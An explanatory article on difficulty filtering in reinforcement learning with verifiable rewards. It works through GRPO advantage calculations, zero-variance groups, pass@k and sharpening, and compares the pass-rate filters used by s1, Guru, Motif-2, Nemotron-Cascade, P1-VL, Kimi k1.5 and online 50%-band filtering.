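# Training language models on problems they rarely solve: difficulty filtering and what it does to learning

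## Pass rates, automatic grading and what reinforcement learning can use

Difficulty filtering means choosing training problems for a language model by how often the model already solves them. Developers of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, do this for a late stage of training. In that stage, a program checks each answer and the training algorithm makes the correct ones more likely. Some developers drop only the problems the model always solves. Others keep mainly the ones it usually fails, on the theory that a model learns little from problems it can already solve.

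One question in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. Suppose a small model attempts it eight times. One attempt reaches the correct answer, 77, and the other seven are wrong, including one that counts 1 as a prime and gets 78 and one that leaves out 2 and gets 75. Each attempt, including its working, is called a rollout. The pass rate is the share of rollouts that the grader marks correct, here one in eight, or 0.125. This is an estimate of the true pass rate, p, which is the share that would be correct over infinitely many rollouts and cannot be observed directly. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye estimated p in *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) from five rollouts per problem on a large set of school arithmetic problems and ten on a smaller set of puzzles.

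Papers define hard problems differently. Pikus and colleagues ranked problems by estimated pass rate and called the lowest tenth hard. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines hard problems as those with no correct rollout in eight. The prime-number question could therefore be hard under the first definition and medium under the second. A zero-pass problem is one with no correct rollout in the samples taken, but the model may still be able to solve it. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time.

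### Grading by program

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on these grades. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe that gave the model a fixed positive reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise. A program called the verifier checks each answer. For the prime-number question, it extracts the final number from the response and compares it with 77. For a coding problem, it runs the model's code against tests, so it needs no single reference solution. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) lists a third kind of verifier, which checks only whether the response follows a formatting rule or some other constraint.

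In mathematics, most verifier errors are rejections of correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. When a rule-based maths checker accepts an answer, the answer is right at least 99% of the time, but on average these checkers accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers. In one audit from the survey, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct, and the checker had most often rejected them because their language, format or notation differed from what it expected. A filter that keeps problems with low pass rates will therefore tend to include some that are easy to solve but hard to grade automatically.

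### GRPO, step by step

Most open reasoning models learn from grades through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which used learned reward models to score answers. RLVR uses the verifier instead. Here is one step on the prime-number question.

1. The current model writes a group of rollouts for the problem. DeepSeek used 64. Eight or sixteen is now the usual choice, and here it is eight.
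2. The verifier grades them: one 1 and seven 0s.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean, 0.125. The success now stands at 0.875 and each failure at −0.125.
4. It divides by the group's standard deviation, which is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.33. The success ends up with +2.65 and each failure with −0.38. These numbers are the advantages.
5. It updates the model, raising the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) in the successful rollout and lowering the probability of those in the failures, each in proportion to its advantage. Two further terms, a clip and a penalty for drifting from a reference model, keep the step small.

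*OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact numbers depend on a convention. Step 4 divides the sum of squared deviations by eight, the number of rollouts. Software that divides by seven instead, as statisticians do when estimating from a sample, gives +2.47 and −0.35.

With four successes in eight, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success gets +1 and each failure −1. With seven in eight, each success gets +0.38 and the lone failure −2.65, whereas with one in eight, the lone success gets +2.65 and each failure −0.38. If the pass rate is p, the mean reward is p and the variance is p(1−p). Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success a weight of √((1−p)/p) and each failure −√(p/(1−p)). Mroueh derives both weights and concludes that GRPO mainly reinforces the rare success on problems the model mostly fails and mainly punishes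 the rare mistake on problems it mostly solves. The weight doesn't depend on how the model reached the answer, so if only one attempt in eight succeeds, a lucky guess gets the same +2.65 as a sound solution.

Only one of the eight rollouts carries the weight of 2.65, so the push towards correct rollouts, averaged over the group, is 2.65/8, or 0.33. When half the group succeeds, four rollouts carry a weight of 1 each and the push is 4/8, or 0.5. These two values are the standard deviations of the groups' rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for any group with at least one success and one failure, the GRPO update on a problem equals this standard deviation times the difference between the average direction that makes correct rollouts more likely and the average direction that makes incorrect ones more likely. So, other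 things equal, the evenly split problem moves the model most, and the one-in-eight problem moves it about two thirds as far.

Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation at all. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Zichen Liu and colleagues proposed in 2025, omits this division (step 4). The push then scales with the variance p(1−p) instead of its square root, so a problem solved one time in eight gets 44% of the push of a problem solved half the time, instead of 66%. Liu and colleagues regard the division as a bias towards very easy and very hard problems. Lambert accepts that it is a bias but sees a drawback to removing it, since a problem where one rollout finally finds the answer may be the one most worth learning from. Bay and Yearick compared the two rules in a simulation of 6,000 problems with starting pass rates taken from real data. GRPO brought the hardest quarter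 to an average pass rate of 0.99, and Dr. GRPO brought it to 0.88. Each simulated problem had its own single parameter, however, so the simulation could not show how learning on one problem helps or harms performance on others, which is the main question for a real language model.

### Groups that carry no signal

The method needs at least one success and one failure among a problem's rollouts. If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem on that step. This is called a zero-variance group. If the model's pass rate on the problem is p, the chance of a zero-variance group is p⁸ + (1−p)⁸, and the chance of a useful, mixed group is 1 − p⁸ − (1−p)⁸.

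| True pass rate p | Chance that a group of eight is mixed | Reward variance p(1−p) | Weight on each success, √((1−p)/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 0.010 | 9.95 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 0.048 | 4.36 |
| 0.125 | 66% | 0.109 | 2.65 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 0.188 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 0.250 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 57% | 0.090 | 0.33 |

The variance peaks at p = 0.5, which is the starting point of the formal argument for training on problems of medium difficulty. Very hard problems have the largest weights in the last column, but those weights apply least often. Larger groups help but take more compute. Bay and Yearick calculate that a problem with p = 0.5 needs 11 rollouts for its average update to reach 95% of what an unlimited group would give, and a problem with p = 0.05 needs 69.

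Real problem sets contain many problems that a model almost never or almost always solves. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 math problems whose compilers had recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. At a group size of eight, 44% of the problems would yield a zero-variance group. At a group size of 64, the figure is still 17%, partly because the model solved 4.0% of the problems in none of its attempts and 7.2% in all of them.

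In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted the groups in which every answer got the same reward while training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems. In one run, 55% of the 800 logged groups of four were all wrong and 14% were all right, which left 31% to learn from. The average pass rate is not enough to predict this share. In a separate measurement with groups of two, the average was 0.325. If every problem were equally hard, 56% of groups would carry no signal at that average, but the measured share was 90%, because the model nearly always failed some problems and nearly always solved others.

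The waste had a large effect on results. Over seven runs with groups of four, training with normalised advantages raised test accuracy only from 25.5% to 28.4%. Training with groups of eight raised it to 81.7%. Nie and colleagues also tried a fixed scale, giving +1 to every correct rollout and −1 to every wrong one regardless of the rest of the group, and reached 73.8% with groups of four. With this scale, an all-wrong group still changes the model. Lowering the probability of the sampled wrong answers leaves more for all other answers, including correct ones if the model already gives them some probability. These results come from one model on fairly easy problems, and in a smaller check on harder ones the gain was too small to be sure of.

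Another remedy is to discard zero-variance groups. DAPO, a training system that Qiying Yu and colleagues released in 2025, drops any problem whose rollouts are all right or all wrong and samples replacements until the batch is full. This is a mild difficulty filter that runs on the current model at every step. Most of the filters in the experiments on hard problems run once, before training, on pass rates that go out of date as the model improves. Pikus and colleagues therefore track the "learnable percentage", the share of training steps on which a group had both right and wrong rollouts.

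Curriculum learning, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named in 2009, orders training examples from easy to hard. Hard-example mining, long common in computer vision, trains a model on the examples it currently gets wrong. Both were developed for supervised learning, where even a hard example comes with its correct answer, so the model can always learn from it. In RLVR the model has to produce the correct answer itself, so GRPO gets no learning signal from a problem the model never solves.

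### Pass@k, coverage and sharpening

A pass rate can rise because the model solves new problems or because it solves the same ones more reliably, and researchers separate the two by giving the model more than one try. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k rollouts is correct. For a single problem it equals 1 − (1−p)ᵏ, so the prime-number question, with p = 0.125, has a pass@1 of 12.5%, a pass@8 of 66% and a pass@32 of 99%. Averaged over a problem set, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. At large k, pass@k measures coverage, the share of problems the model can solve at least once in many attempts.

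Suppose a set has four problems and training changes their pass rates as follows.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Problem B | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Problem C | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Problem D | 0.02 | 0 |
| Average pass@1 | 23.5% | 45.5% |
| Average pass@256 | 99.7% | 74.9% |

Accuracy has nearly doubled and coverage has dropped by a quarter. Someone who looked only at accuracy would think the model was much better. It now reliably solves two problems it used to solve sometimes, but it no longer solves one it used to solve one time in fifty. This is sharpening, which means raising pass@1 on problems the model could already sometimes solve, without solving new ones.

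*DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning improved the model's majority vote over many samples but not its pass@k. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, across several model families and in mathematics, code and visual reasoning. The trained models had higher pass rates at small k, but the untrained ones overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine points at 128 attempts. They also found that pass@256 fell during training while pass@1 rose. Nie and colleagues found a milder version, in which pass@1 rose by 11.9 points and pass@100 by 2.2.

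Coverage can overstate a model's ability because, given enough attempts, a model may reach the right number through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the working for the GSM8K problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the untrained model's 25 such problems and for 23 of the trained model's 25. On those problems, at least, high coverage was mostly not due to luck.

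The experiments of 2025 and 2026 address two questions. The first is whether a difficulty filter changes what a model learns or only saves the computation that would have gone into groups of attempts with no signal. The second is whether training on hard problems lets a model solve problems that it could not solve before in any reasonable number of attempts, or whether, like training on easier ones, it mostly sharpens abilities the model already has.

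## How released models were trained on problems filtered by pass rate

The s1 model of January 2025 used the simplest form of difficulty filter, but for supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a worked solution token by token, so the model can learn from a question it would never have solved by itself. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, more than half of them from one online collection of mathematics problems, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a solution to each. Removing failed requests and badly formatted questions left 51,581.

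Two smaller models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, then attempted every question, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each attempt with the reference solution. The team dropped any question that either model got right, which left 24,496. They used two models because a single model sometimes gets an easy question wrong. If each model solves an easy question nine times in ten and their errors are independent, filtering with one model would keep that question 10% of the time, and filtering with both would keep it 1% of the time. The team later trained the larger of the two models.

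To get down to 1,000 questions, the team repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question within it, favouring questions with long solutions. Of these, 384 never went through the difficulty check because they came from datasets the team already considered good enough.

The resulting model solved 15 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a US school mathematics competition. A model trained on a thousand questions drawn at random solved 11, and one trained on a thousand spread over subjects without regard to difficulty solved 8. Training on the thousand questions with the longest solutions gave a slightly higher score than s1's selection on a test of PhD-level science (59.6% against 57.6%) and a lower score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems (90.4% against 93.0%). On the AIME, the 95% interval for the difference between that model and s1 ran from 37 percentage points lower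 to no difference. A model trained on all 59,000 questions solved 16 AIME problems and scored nearly the same as s1 on the other two tests, but its training took 394 GPU-hours instead of 7.

The thousand selected problems therefore matched the full pool with about a fiftieth of the compute, but there is no sign that they taught the model more. It is also unclear how much the difficulty filter contributed. The comparison set meant to isolate difficulty used solution length to choose problems, and no set used only the two models' failures.

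### Which model measures the pass rate

RLVR needs a more precise estimate of the pass rate than s1 used, because GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong rollouts. Two attempts can show that a problem is not trivial, but they can't distinguish a problem the model solves one time in ten from one it never solves.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used 32 attempts per problem. They built Guru, a collection of about 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and the simulation of computer programs. A weak model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) and a strong one (a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3) each attempted every candidate 16 times. Cheng and colleagues then dropped a problem in any of three cases:

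- The weak model solved it at least 15 times, so there was little left to learn.
- The strong model never solved it, which often means that the problem is ambiguous, has a wrong answer key or needs outside tools.
- The weak model solved it more often than the strong one. They traced many such cases to wrong answer keys, and suspect that the weak model had memorised the wrong answer during earlier training.

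The third rule must also remove some sound problems by chance. If two models each solve a problem half the time, the "weak" one still has about a 43% chance of solving it more often over 16 runs each.

In mathematics, where they had more problems than they needed, Cheng and colleagues also dropped those that the strong model solved at least 75% of the time, unless it beat the weak model by more than 6 runs in 16. For example, they dropped a problem if the weak model solved it in 10 runs and the strong model in 14, but kept it if the scores were 4 and 14. In science, where a small language model does the grading and makes more mistakes, they required a gap of at least 8 runs. Together the rules removed 54% of the mathematics problems that had survived earlier cleaning, 24% of the code problems and 89% of the science problems.

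Guru's pass rates come with the dataset, so other developers can reuse them. But a pass rate describes one model, and a problem that is hard for Qwen2.5-7B may be easy for the model someone else wants to train. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025), a training report from the company Motif Technologies, addresses this by filtering twice. Motif's team took mathematics and code problems from Guru, filtered them by the supplied pass rates, and then filtered again using five rollouts per problem from their own model just before reinforcement learning. They had also learned not to rely on an early checkpoint when choosing training settings, because settings that improved its AIME 2024 results by about 18% gave no gain, or a loss, on the later model. Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, also measured difficulty with the model they were about to train, using ten samples per problem.

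Other teams measured pass rates with a substitute model, usually to save compute. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *P1-VL*, trained two models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters, on physics olympiad problems with diagrams. They measured pass rates for both with Qwen3-VL-30B, using 72 rollouts per problem, or roughly 580,000 rollouts for 8,033 problems. The larger model starts out stronger (an average of 33.9 points against 29.7 on the olympiad exams they tested), so it would probably solve a problem labelled 0.5 more than half the time.

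In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They used an older 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, AceReason-Nemotron-7B, to identify problems that were too easy, and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 to identify problems that were broken or too hard.

A full attempt at a question that needs web search takes a lot of compute. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) describes a test that takes less. A strong general model answers each web question 32 times from memory, and the question stays in the training set only if the pass rate is below 0.3. This pass rate measures whether the model already knows the answer, not how hard the answer is to find. For questions that don't need web search, the team sampled attempts from the model to be trained and stopped as soon as the result was settled.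 For example, if the rule requires at least one success, sampling can stop at the first one.

### Where to cut

| Recipe | Model that measured | Attempts | Too easy | Too hard or faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guru | Qwen2.5-7B and a 30B Qwen3 | 16 each | 7B solves 15 or 16 | 30B solves none, or fewer than the 7B |
| Motif-2, mathematics and code | The model itself, before reinforcement learning | 5 | 5 correct | 0 correct |
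| Motif-2, instruction following | The same | 5 | 3 or more correct | 0 correct |
| Nemotron-Cascade, mathematics | AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 16 | 12 or more correct | Answer key fails a majority vote of DeepSeek-R1's attempts |
| Nemotron-Cascade, code | AceReason-Nemotron-7B and DeepSeek-R1 | 8 each | 7B solves all 8 | R1 solves none |
| P1-VL | Qwen3-VL-30B | 72 | Above 0.7, later above 0.5 | 0 correct, unless a stronger model could repair the problem |

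Most of these cuts are meant to avoid zero-variance groups, which is the reason Motif's team gives. Its band for mathematics is (0, 0.8]. With five rollouts per problem, the only possible pass rates are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the band removes only problems whose rollouts all passed or all failed.

The band for instruction following, (0, 0.4], does select for hard problems, since it keeps only those the model solved in one or two of five rollouts. But five rollouts give only a rough estimate of the pass rate, so a problem the model really solves 60% of the time has a 31% chance of falling in the band.

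The lower cut has the same weakness. A problem that the model solves 5% of the time has a 77% chance of scoring zero in five rollouts, a 44% chance in 16, and a 2% chance in 72. A filter that discards zero-pass problems after five rollouts therefore loses most of the very hard but solvable problems, which a builder would want to keep if hard problems do extend a model's reasoning.

As a second reason for the upper cut, Luo and colleagues argue that problems the model already solves reliably speed up entropy collapse, in which the model's answers become less varied and it stops exploring. A science model was trained with stricter limits at both ends. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) describes a filter that samples eight rollouts from the starting model and keeps problems with pass rates between 0.125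 and 0.875, which, read strictly, means two to six successes. This would narrowly exclude the prime-number question, with one success in eight, whereas Motif's rule for mathematics would keep it if any of its five rollouts succeeded.

Pass rates also depend on how many tokens the model may write. In the first phase of mathematics training for Nemotron-Cascade, which had a limit of 24,000 tokens, 30% to 50% of responses initially hit the limit before reaching an answer. When Wang and colleagues later raised the limit from 32,000 to 40,000 tokens, accuracy on the hardest AIME problems rose from about 30% to 40%. Measuring difficulty under a tight limit will therefore cause some problems to be labeled hard because their solutions are long.

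### Filtering once or throughout training

Motif's team filtered problems before training because replacing them at every step, as DAPO does, uses up rollouts during the run. But pass rates measured before training go out of date as the model learns.

Wang and colleagues filtered mathematics problems both before and during training. They first removed the problems that the 7B model solved at least 75% of the time, which cut the set from 49,000 to 14,000. After each epoch (a full pass through the problems), they used the rollouts from training to drop every problem with a pass rate of 0% or 100%, which required no extra sampling. They returned each dropped hard problem with a probability of 10%, because the model may since have learned to solve it, and each dropped easy one with a probability of 1%, to guard against forgetting.

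Suppose the model solves 300 of 1,000 problems on every attempt, 200 on none and 500 on some. The next epoch would contain all 500 of the mixed problems, about 20 of those it never solved and about 3 of those it always solved. Without the filter, half the problems would provide no training signal. Wang and colleagues say that with the filter, about 90% of their training samples provided one, and that accuracy became much more stable, especially late in training.

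The run is short, which limits the effect of the return rates. At 128 problems a step, one pass over 14,000 problems takes about 110 steps, and each of the three stages for the 8B model lasted 100 to 200 steps. The whole run therefore makes only a handful of passes, or somewhat more because the filter shortens each pass. Over five passes, a dropped easy problem has about a 5% chance of returning and a dropped hard one about 41%.

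Over the whole mathematics stage, the 8B model's score on AIME 2025 rose from 75.2% to 81.9%. The token limit also grew during this stage, and Wang and colleagues call longer reasoning the key driver, so the filter's share of the gain is unknown.

P1-VL's developers kept their original pass rates and changed the threshold between stages. In the first stage they trained on problems with pass rates above 0 and up to 0.7, and in the second they lowered the upper limit to 0.5. In the third they added problems with a pass rate of 0, and for the larger model they doubled the group size from 8 to 16, which gives a rare success more chances to appear. When they trained without lowering the threshold, response length and scores stayed roughly flat through the first two stages, whereas both rose when they lowered it. This is one of the few direct tests of a difficulty schedule in a released model,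 but it compares training curves and does not show whether the gain lasts to the end of a longer run.

Kimi k1.5's developers used their ten-sample pass rates to remove most of the trivial problems before training. During training, they tracked the success rate of each remaining problem and drew problems with probability proportional to one minus that rate. A problem with a success rate of 0.1 is therefore drawn nine times as often as one at 0.9, and problems gradually come up less often as the model gets better at them. The drawback is that a problem the model can never solve keeps the highest weight.

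### Wrong answer keys and guessable answers

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 problems in a pool have wrong answer keys. The verifier rejects every correct answer to those 200, so each gets 0 passes in 16 attempts. Another 784 problems have correct keys but are so hard for the model that they also get 0 passes. Wrong keys make up 2% of the pool but about 20% of the 984 zero-pass problems, so training on the zero-pass problems raises the share of wrong keys tenfold.

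More sampling can raise the share of faulty problems in the set. If the model's true pass rate on each of the 784 sound problems is 5%, going from 16 rollouts to 72 would remove all but about 44 of them, because the model would solve the rest at least once. The 200 faulty problems would remain and make up 82% of the set. If the model cannot solve any of the 784, the faulty share stays at 20%.

How much harm a wrong answer key does depends on the training algorithm. Under GRPO, a group of rollouts that are all marked wrong contributes no update, so the faulty problem only wastes compute until a rollout happens to match the key. That rollout then gets a very large weight. Under the fixed scale that Nie and colleagues tried, the faulty problem pushes the model away from the correct answer at every step.

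Developers usually screen out flawed problems by checking whether a stronger model can solve them, as Guru and Nemotron-Cascade do. This also removes sound problems that the stronger model cannot solve, so the training set can be no harder than that model can manage. Luo and colleagues tried to repair zero-pass physics problems before excluding them. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash to check each problem for a mismatched picture or a missing quantity and to rewrite unclear wording, and they excluded the problems they could not fix.

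The same issue appears in the worked solutions used for supervised fine-tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues had Gemini's solutions to their thousand questions graded, and only 53.6% were correct. They kept the wrong ones because they cared more about teaching the model to reason through a problem than about correct answers.

Other problems have correct answer keys, but a model can guess the answer without solving the problem. Kimi k1.5's developers excluded multiple-choice, true-or-false and proof questions for this reason. They had a model guess the answer to each remaining problem eight times without writing any reasoning, and removed the problem if any guess was right.

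The test catches more problems when the answer has few possible values. In eight tries, a random guesser would get a four-option question right at least once 90% of the time, a single-digit answer (0 to 9) 57% of the time, and an AIME answer (a whole number from 0 to 999) less than 1% of the time. A language model guesses better than chance, so the test also catches problems whose answers are predictable from the wording or familiar from earlier training. The test matters most when the rest of the recipe favours low pass rates, because a lucky guess on a hard problem may be the only success in its group of attempts.

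### Comparing filtered and unfiltered training

Filtering problems by difficulty also changes the mix of subjects a model practises. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that filtering one dataset by difficulty raised the share of abstract topics, such as manifolds and field theory, and reduced the share of routine calculus. From a second dataset, the same project kept only the 6,702 problems that a 32-billion-parameter model rarely solved. Motif's team found that combinatorics made up half of their mathematics problems, and resampled to give number theory, combinatorics, algebra and geometry equal shares. Unless a team corrects for the change in subjects, a comparison of filtered with unfiltered training also compares training on different mixes of subjects.

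Cheng and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Base for 200 steps each, one on the unfiltered Guru mathematics problems and one on the filtered, harder ones. They tested both models on mathematics, code and questions about tables.

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.8 | 78.6 | +2.8 |
| AMC (school competition) | 52.1 | 58.4 | +6.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 21.7 | +5.9 |
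| HumanEval (basic programming) | 82.3 | 73.1 | −9.2 |
| LiveCodeBench (harder programming) | 11.1 | 10.7 | −0.4 |
| HiTab (tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 | −3.0 |
| MultiHiertt (harder tables) | 32.0 | 35.5 | +3.5 |

The filter helped in mathematics, most of all on the harder tests, but hurt basic programming. The model trained on filtered problems collapsed on HumanEval after about 100 steps. Cheng and colleagues conclude that aggressive filtering makes sense for a team that only wants high scores in one subject but is risky for a general model.

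The smaller differences in the table mean little. Each test had at most 200 problems, mostly with one attempt per problem, and each score is the run's best within 200 steps. A gap of three or four points can easily arise by chance on a test of that size.

Outside text reasoning, hard filtering can do worse than no filter. *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026) reports experiments on a visual task in which a model must locate the object a person intends to use. Following an existing approach, the model's developers first kept only the samples it had failed before reinforcement learning. After 500 steps, accuracy was 61.7%, compared with 64.5% for a random selection. They then excluded samples on which every rollout was wrong and mixed hard, medium and easy samples in a ratio of 1 to 6 to 3.

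Cheng and colleagues also measured pass@k for the models they trained on the whole filtered Guru collection. On AIME, the untrained 7B model caught up with the trained one at 64 attempts, the same pattern Yue and colleagues had found, while the trained 32B model stayed ahead of its starting point throughout. On zebra puzzles, where the solver uses a list of clues to work out who lives where, both trained models solved more problems than their starting points even with many attempts. These gains in coverage were larger on zebra puzzles, which models probably meet less often in pretraining than AIME problems. The training data mixed six subjects and there was no unfiltered run at the same scale, so it is unclear whether the difficulty filter contributed to the gains.

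## The case for problems solved about half the time

Developers have mostly chosen pass-rate bands by trial and error. Bae, Hong and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a model has most to learn from problems it solves about half the time (*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, 2025, presented at EACL 2026). They also built a filter that measures pass rates again at every training step and keeps only problems with a pass rate near 50%.

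### Why the argument favours one half

The argument assumes that the model gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty, scaled by a number β, for drifting away from the model it started as. The best possible model under this trade-off is the starting model with the probability of every correct answer multiplied by e^(1/β), and all the probabilities then rescaled to add up to one. With β = 1 the multiplier is 2.72, so a problem that the starting model solves half the time would end up with a pass rate of 73%. The prime-number question, which starts at 12.5%, would end up at 28%.

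Bae and colleagues measure how much a problem can teach by the distance between the starting model and this best model. The distance is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For a problem with pass rate p, it is

D = ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β

If β is large, this simplifies. Write t for 1/β, which is then small.

1. e^t is about 1 + t + t²/2, so the expression inside the logarithm is about 1 + p(t + t²/2).
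2. ln(1 + ε) is about ε − ε²/2, so the logarithm is about pt + p(1−p)t²/2.
3. Subtracting pt leaves p(1−p)t²/2, which is p(1−p)/(2β²).

The only part that differs between problems is p(1−p), the variance of the reward, which is highest at p = 0.5. The variance matters because the best model changes an answer's probability only if some answers get a higher reward than others. If the pass rate is 0 or 1, every answer gets the same reward, so the starting model is already the best one and the distance is zero.

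### What the bound leaves open

Bae and colleagues present this as a lower bound of p(1−p)/(2β²) on the distance. They describe it as a bound on expected improvement, but it bounds the distance to the best model, not how far one update moves towards it.

A lower bound also isn't enough to rank problems. With β = 1, the bound is 0.125 for a problem with p = 0.5 and 0.055 for the prime-number question, but the prime-number question may still be worth more.

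The exact formula gives D = 0.120 at β = 1 and p = 0.5, slightly below its supposed minimum, because the proof drops the smaller terms. The pass rate at which D is largest also depends on β. It is 0.49 when β is 10, 0.42 when β is 1, and 0.10 when β is 0.1. So the case for problems solved about half the time holds only if the penalty is heavy enough to allow just small changes. Under a light penalty, D is largest for hard problems, where the model has more room to improve.

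*Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) showed that the improvement from one update is at most proportional to the variance times a second factor, which measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its weights. A problem with almost no variance therefore can't help much, but high variance doesn't guarantee a large improvement. *Prompt replay* (2026) uses the same argument to favor problems with a 50% pass rate. That conclusion follows only if the second factor is about the same for every problem. In the basic algorithms, this factor adds up over the tokens of an answer, so it will tend to be larger for problems with long solutions, which are often the hard ones.

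The bound uses raw rewards, but GRPO divides each reward by the group's standard deviation. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, repeated the calculation with normalised rewards. Every problem with a pass rate p strictly between 0 and 1 then has a variance of 1, so the distance is about the same for all of them. The size of GRPO's push, √(p(1−p)), still varies. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, calculated how fast the pass rate rises under GRPO, assuming very large groups and no influence between problems, and got [p(1−p)]^(3/2). The table gives each quantity as a share of its value at p = 0.5.

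| Quantity | p = 0.3 | p = 0.125 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on distance, p(1−p) | 84% | 44% | 19% |
| Size of GRPO's push, √(p(1−p)) | 92% | 66% | 44% |
| Speed at which the pass rate rises, [p(1−p)]^(3/2) | 77% | 29% | 8% |

All of them peak at one half but are fairly flat near the peak, so they give good reason to avoid the extremes but little reason to prefer a narrow band to a fairly wide one.

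### Filtering during training

At each step, Bae and colleagues' filter uses the model's current pass rates, taken from the same rollouts that GRPO will train on.

1. Sort the problems by how often the model has attempted them, fewest first.
2. Start 16 rollouts for each of several problems at once.
3. When a problem's rollouts finish, compute its pass rate. If the rate falls inside the band, add the problem and its rollouts to the batch.
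4. When the batch holds 16 problems, cancel any unfinished rollouts and update the model.

A filter that only drops problems leaves batches of different sizes, which can make training unstable. Here the batch is always full, but the rejected problems require extra rollouts.

As the band narrows, it quickly becomes more likely to reject an ideal problem by chance. With 16 attempts, a problem with a true pass rate of exactly 0.5 falls within a band from 0.3 to 0.7 92% of the time. It falls within a band from 0.4 to 0.6, which requires seven, eight or nine successes, only 55% of the time.

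These bands are balanced, meaning symmetric around 0.5. Bae and colleagues also tried skewed filters, which remove only the easiest or only the hardest problems. One drops every problem the model solves at least 60% of the time but keeps those it never solves.

### Results on five mathematics benchmarks

Bae and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on about 1,100 worked solutions, then trained it with GRPO for 256 steps. They tested it on MATH500, AIME, AMC, MinervaMath (university-level quantitative problems) and OlympiadBench. For the one-off filters, they measured pass rates before training and kept problems with rates between 0.2 and 0.8.

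| Training of the 3B model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 20.2 |
| Plain GRPO, no filter | 26.3 |
| One-off filter, pass rates from the model itself | 26.3 |
| One-off filter, pass rates from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.4 |
| Skewed filters (six versions) | 23.8 to 25.9 |
| Balanced, above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
| Balanced, 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 |
| Balanced, 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| Balanced, 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
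| Balanced, 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |

(The five scores listed for the widest balanced band average 28.1, not 27.3.)

With the same 0.2 to 0.8 band, filtering throughout training beat a one-off filter based on the 7B model's pass rates by 1.4 points and one based on the 3B model's own pass rates by 3.5. Surprisingly, the 7B model's pass rates worked better than the 3B model's own. This may be because the 7B model's ability on the training problems was between the 3B model's ability at the start and at the end of training, so the problems of medium difficulty for the 7B model suited more of the run. Filtering throughout training avoided this mismatch by keeping the batches about equally difficult for the 3B model, which made them steadily harder for any fixed model.

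The gains are smaller than the headline figures suggest. Bae and colleagues report gains of up to 10 points on AIME for the 3B model, but that test has only 30 problems, and the gain over plain GRPO amounts to solving four problems instead of one. The abstract's "+12%" is the 7B model's gain on AMC over its score before reinforcement learning, and its gain over plain GRPO is 4.8 points. Averaged over the five tests, the 7B model scored 39.6 with plain GRPO, 39.9 when the filter removed only the zero-variance groups, and 41.8 with the 0.3 to 0.7 band.

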